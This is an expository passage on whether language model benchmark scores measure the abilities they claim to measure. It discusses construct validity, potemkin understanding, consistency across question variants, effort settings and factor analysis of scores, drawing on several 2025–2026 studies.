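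Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they cannot measure directly, such as a personality trait or the ability to reason. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several parts of construct validity, which the table applies to a test of sorting.

| Part | What should be true of a test of sorting |
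|---|---|
| Face validity | The items look like sorting problems |
| Content validity | The items cover all the important kinds of sorting, including long lists and repeated values |
| Ecological validity | The items resemble the sorting that people want done, such as ordering the rows of a table |
| Predictive validity | Models with higher scores go on to do such work better |
| Criterion validity | Scores agree with an accepted measure of sorting, if one exists |
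| Convergent validity | Scores correlate with scores on other tests of sorting |
| Discriminant validity | Scores correlate less with tests of other abilities, such as resolving pronouns |

Face validity is the easiest kind of validity to achieve and the least informative. A prompt to shift a string and then sort it looks like a test of shifting, even though the shift doesn't change the answer.

Bean and colleagues reviewed how well the makers of language model benchmarks deal with these matters. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and found 2,189 candidates. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced a suitable new benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was supposed to measure, how its makers chose the items, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

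About 78% of the articles defined the ability they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. These percentages are somewhat rough because reviewers often disagreed. When Bean and colleagues had 46 of the articles reviewed twice, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

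Skill-centred datasets do well on several of the review's eight recommendations. Their makers define a narrow ability, measure it separately from other abilities and can draw the items at random. The datasets are weakest on realism, because the tasks can be ones that people rarely need done. Berthon and colleagues' digit items come from a precisely defined set, but hardly anyone needs a language model to move the last digit of a number to the front.

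Broader benchmarks tend to have the opposite problem. The review's worked example is GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics word problems. Its makers wanted to probe informal reasoning, and they attribute the difficulty of the problems to a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but they want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. They suggest labelling each problem with how much of each skill it requires, which would make GSM8K more like a skill-centred dataset.

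### Why a few questions work for people

Teachers often use a handful of questions to judge whether a pupil understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and why it may not work for language models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with one or two questions.

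The paper makes this precise. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that labels every relevant string as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \text{imply} \quad f = f^*.$$

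A person who answers all the questions in $S$ correctly must therefore understand the concept. A language model, however, might have an interpretation outside $\mathcal{F}_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on every question in $S$ but differs from it on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages.

A person who can define a concept clearly can usually apply it, and one study tested whether the same is true of language models. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. When they had to say whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, which is 0.55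 of the error rate expected from guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

The models in this experiment are several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The claim that people would not fail in this way is also based on examples, not a measured comparison. Neither limitation affects the logical point that a list of the mistakes people make may leave out some that a language model makes.

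The items in a skill-centred dataset require a model to apply the skill, so the model's ability to define the skill is not mistaken for an ability to use it. But the model may still succeed through a shortcut that the dataset's designers did not foresee.

### Strong benchmark scores and invented languages

Even if a model uses the skill on every item, the items may cover only a small part of what people mean by the skill's name. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, found a large gap of this kind using tasks based on invented languages. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3, running Qwen3 both with and without written reasoning. The prompts described the rules of each language in English but gave no examples of correct output.

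The tasks fell into three groups. In the first, models had to write a story in a language built from pairs of letters that are rare in English. In the second, they had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". In the third, they had to translate between two invented systems. The ending "-jx", for instance, marked the present tense in one and the past tense in the other. The hardest translation combined about 17 rules, and its correct answer shared no characters with the prompt; even spaces and full stops had new symbols.

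Each model answered each task 50 times. Every model showed some sign of following the rules on every task except the hardest translation, and Qwen3 with written reasoning sometimes produced a perfect translation. Zimmerman and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, since following familiar English patterns would often have led to a wrong answer.

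Performance on the hardest translation was much worse. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how similar its characters were to those of the correct answer. The median was 0.65 for Qwen3 with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo-2 and Llama-3. OLMo-2 had scored 85.6% on IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions that a program can check. Llama-3 had scored 81.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

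Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that at least some of these benchmarks lack construct validity. That conclusion is reasonable if someone reads the IFEval score as a measure of general instruction following, because a test of that ability should include some long, unfamiliar instructions. If the score is only supposed to describe performance on instructions like those in IFEval, the new result does not contradict it.

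The translation is also harder. A model that applied each of 17 rules correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a fully correct translation only 42% of the time. This could explain why few answers were perfect, but not why the median similarity was zero. The experiment also can't show whether a model failed to understand the rules or understood them but had trouble writing the unusual symbols. And the researchers cite GPT-4's benchmark scores but tested GPT-4o, so the comparison for that model is only approximate. The evidence is strong that the benchmark scores did not carry over to the new tasks, but much weaker about why.

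### Predicting success elsewhere

A model's score on a random sample of items is a good predictor of its score on other items from the same source. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 95% of a sample of exam questions correctly and can be expected to get about 95% of another sample right. Predicting performance on different tasks requires a further assumption. Arora and Goyal note the same limit in their measure of competence, which does not capture how a model performs when the distribution of texts changes.

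Even a small change in the problems can stop a skill score from predicting performance. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that candidates take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. This choice is a hidden part of the test's distribution, so a model's score would not predict how it does on similar problems with larger numbers.

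Testing a skill with unfamiliar partners, as Berthon and colleagues did, makes the third premise more credible because it varies one thing that is likely to change in use. But success at shifting digits with an unfamiliar partner does not show, for example, whether the model can shift strings of letters or follow a prompt that describes the shift without using the skill token.

### Average success and reliability

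A model that always succeeds on 80% of the items and always fails on the rest has the same competence, as Arora and Goyal define it, as a model that succeeds 80% of the time on every item. If a user runs each item four times and needs a correct answer every time, the first model will meet this requirement on 80% of the items and the second on about 41%.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from average success. They wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The final test has 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same ability and steps. Each model answered every question six times.

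From these answers the researchers calculated the chance that a model would be right in four tries at each of the four questions, or 16 tries in all. If $c$ of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}.$$

A question's score is 1 if all six answers are correct, but only 5/15, or one third, if five are. A family's consistency score is the product of the scores for its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in a family's 24 answers therefore has an average success rate of 96% and a consistency score of 33%.

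The five best models averaged 96% to 98% on a single try. Their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. If every try had the same chance of success and errors were independent, a single-try rate of 97% would give a consistency score of about 61%. The actual average was higher because the mistakes clustered on certain questions, so most families had none.

Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Kelly and colleagues argue that a model that lacked the ability would tend to fail the whole family. On this evidence, the models usually had the ability but failed because of something particular to one question. Success on three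 questions therefore did not guarantee success on a fourth that the researchers had designed to be equivalent.

The consistency scores do not measure how reliable these models are on ordinary simple questions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed, although nearly all the models in the main test came out later. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. There is also no human consistency score for comparison, because people answered the original questions only once each. They got 91% right without tools.

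### Why a low score may not show that a skill is absent

A model can fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill. Kelly and colleagues varied how much reasoning the same models wrote before answering, a setting developers call effort.

| Model | Single try, low effort | Single try, highest effort | All 16 tries, low effort | All 16 tries, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.3% | 91.7% | 35.3% | 67.6% |
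| Gemini 4 Carbon | 90.9% | 95.6% | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.9% | 97.8% | 74.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.9% | 96.8% | 86.8% | 85.8% |

A tester who saw only the low-effort scores would underestimate what the first three models can do. The effect of more effort depends on the skill. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A score that stays low at high effort is better evidence that a model lacks the ability, but it isn't proof.

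On the hardest invented-language translation, Qwen3 had a median similarity of 0.65 with written reasoning and no more than 0.06 without it. The weights were the same in both cases, so the lower score can hardly mean that the model was incapable of the translation.

Refusals and answer formats also affect a skill score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time in Kelly and colleagues' test, apparently because of safety filters, and counting the refusals as failures lowered its consistency score by 4.4 percentage points. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a structured answer format, which can itself be difficult to produce. They recommend testing such formats separately and allowing retries.

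A model may have an ability that it doesn't display at low effort, a gap that resembles the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. The low-effort score is still the relevant one for someone who will use the model at low effort, but it doesn't describe the model under all conditions.

### Adding up skill scores

The simplest way to estimate general ability from skill scores is to average them. Suppose one model has a competence of 1 on nine skills and 0 on a tenth, while another has 0.9 on all ten. Both average 0.9. If every task requires five of the ten skills, chosen at random, the first model succeeds on half of the tasks and the second on 59%, assuming independent errors. But the first model always succeeds if the tasks never require the tenth skill, and always fails if they all require it. Interpreting the average as general ability therefore requires specifying which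 tasks matter and how often each skill occurs in them. These calculations also assume that a model can combine skills it learned separately, which it may not be able to do.

Psychologists give many tests to many people and look at which scores rise and fall together. Two tests of the same ability should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should correlate less (discriminant validity). If every test correlates equally with every other, the correlations give no evidence that the tests measure separate abilities.

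The latent factor model expresses this as

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ is a list of one test-taker's scores, $f$ is a shorter list of hidden abilities called factors, and $e$ contains the errors specific to each test. The matrix $L$ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor.

Take two tests of sorting and two of resolving pronouns, with all scores and factors on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose each test has a loading of 0.9 on its own factor and 0 on the other:

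$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_3 \\ x_4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} f_{\text{sort}} \\ f_{\text{pronoun}} \end{pmatrix} + e.$$

A language model with $f_{\text{sort}} = 1$ and $f_{\text{pronoun}} = -0.5$ should score about 0.9 on both sorting tests and about −0.45 on both pronoun tests. If the errors are independent, the two sorting tests correlate at $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The correlation between a sorting test and a pronoun test also depends on how closely the two factors are related. If the factors correlate at 0.3, the two tests correlate at $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 \approx 0.24$, and the tests clearly separate two abilities. If the factors correlate at 1, every pair of tests correlates at 0.81, and there is no reason to speak of two abilities.

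### What the common factor measures

Scores on language model benchmarks look more like the second case. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard. The tests covered skills such as detecting sarcasm, tracking objects as people swap them and working out dates. The average correlation between two tests was 0.64. In an ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tests' shared variance.

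Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so a statistical procedure that looks for something common to all the tests will pick up size, even if no general ability exists. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores along an S-shaped curve. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and each was strongest on a different group of tests.

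The case for size is weaker than this suggests. Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without information about size, and the largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the variation. So changing the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference. Size explained less than half of the variation in the original factor, and the average correlation between tests was still 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size.

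Earlier studies also found a strong common factor. Kearns describes work by Ilić and Gignac, who analysed 591 models after removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", explained 66% of the variance in scores. Model size explained only about a quarter of the variation in this factor. The rest may reflect the amount and quality of the training data.

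The common factor is useful for prediction, whatever it is. Kearns left out one test at a time and predicted the higher scores on it from the models' other results. The average squared error was 1.16 with the new method, 1.47 with an existing method that also summarises the other tests, and 3.56 with model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$), but the new method beat model size alone on all 19 tests. A model's scores on other tests therefore help a good deal in forecasting roughly how it will do on an unfamiliar one. This is the best argument for the fourth premise, and it doesn't require deciding what general ability is.

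However, the correlations come from comparing very different models, ranging from below 1 billion to above 140 billion parameters. Among models of similar overall strength, a common factor accounts for less of the variation in scores, and differences between skills account for more. Even in Kearns's broad sample, some pairs of tests were only weakly correlated, such as understanding sports and working out who is lying, which had a correlation of 0.11.

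A total can also hide a serious weakness in one model. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Gemini 4 Hydrogen had an overall consistency score of 69%, but it scored 93% on mathematical and symbolic questions and 48% on vision. A user who wants it to read charts needs the vision score. Skill scores show differences that a total can hide, as did the skill-slices that Moayeri and colleagues used to compare models with nearly equal totals. Separate scores are more useful for choosing or repairing a particular model, although a common factor is better for prediction across a wide range of models.

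### Nomological networks

Researchers can't tell what a factor means from statistics alone. The label "reasoning" on a group of correlated tests is one researcher's interpretation, and another might call the same group "reading long questions carefully". Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should first define an ability like reasoning, and compares three philosophical accounts of how a test can measure it.

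The causal account of validity, which Borsboom defended in 2004, holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of Paris, but not convincingly for anything as broad as reasoning. The inferential account of Messick and Kane holds that validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the scores. This avoids the question of whether the ability exists, but Freiesleben thinks it gives little help in working out what the ability is.

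Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. On this view, an ability gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other abilities and to observable results. Someone who says that a model can reason is therefore making many predictions, for example that it will continue number sequences, complete syllogisms and plan several steps ahead, and also do fairly well on tests of working memory. A test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these predictions.

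Human reasoning already has a well-supported network in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Freiesleben suggests starting from this theory even for language models, because people who hear that a model can reason will assume the word has its human meaning. Researchers can then revise the network where models turn out to differ from people. The network also makes it easier to notice when a benchmark covers only part of an ability, a fault known as construct underrepresentation.

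Borsboom has objected that few psychological terms belong to a network precise enough to identify them. Freiesleben replies that this may be a limitation of the simple networks psychologists have used. Researchers can easily give the same language model hundreds of tests, which is hard to do with people.

Some evidence suggests that the human network will need considerable revision. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to fit factors from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to language model scores and could not get an acceptable result. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but was one of the kinds of question the models did worst on. The researchers had selected the questions to make models fail,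 so the exact figure would be different for everyday questions. But it is clearly unsafe to assume that a model that can solve logic puzzles can also count the objects in a picture.

A network for a narrow skill such as sorting would be much smaller. It might predict that competence at sorting digits correlates with competence at sorting words, that this competence persists with new partner skills, and that models with higher scores make fewer mistakes when they rank the entries of a table. Researchers can test each prediction separately. The experiments on digits have tested the second, with mixed results. Testing the first and third would require new datasets, including some with tables that people need sorted.
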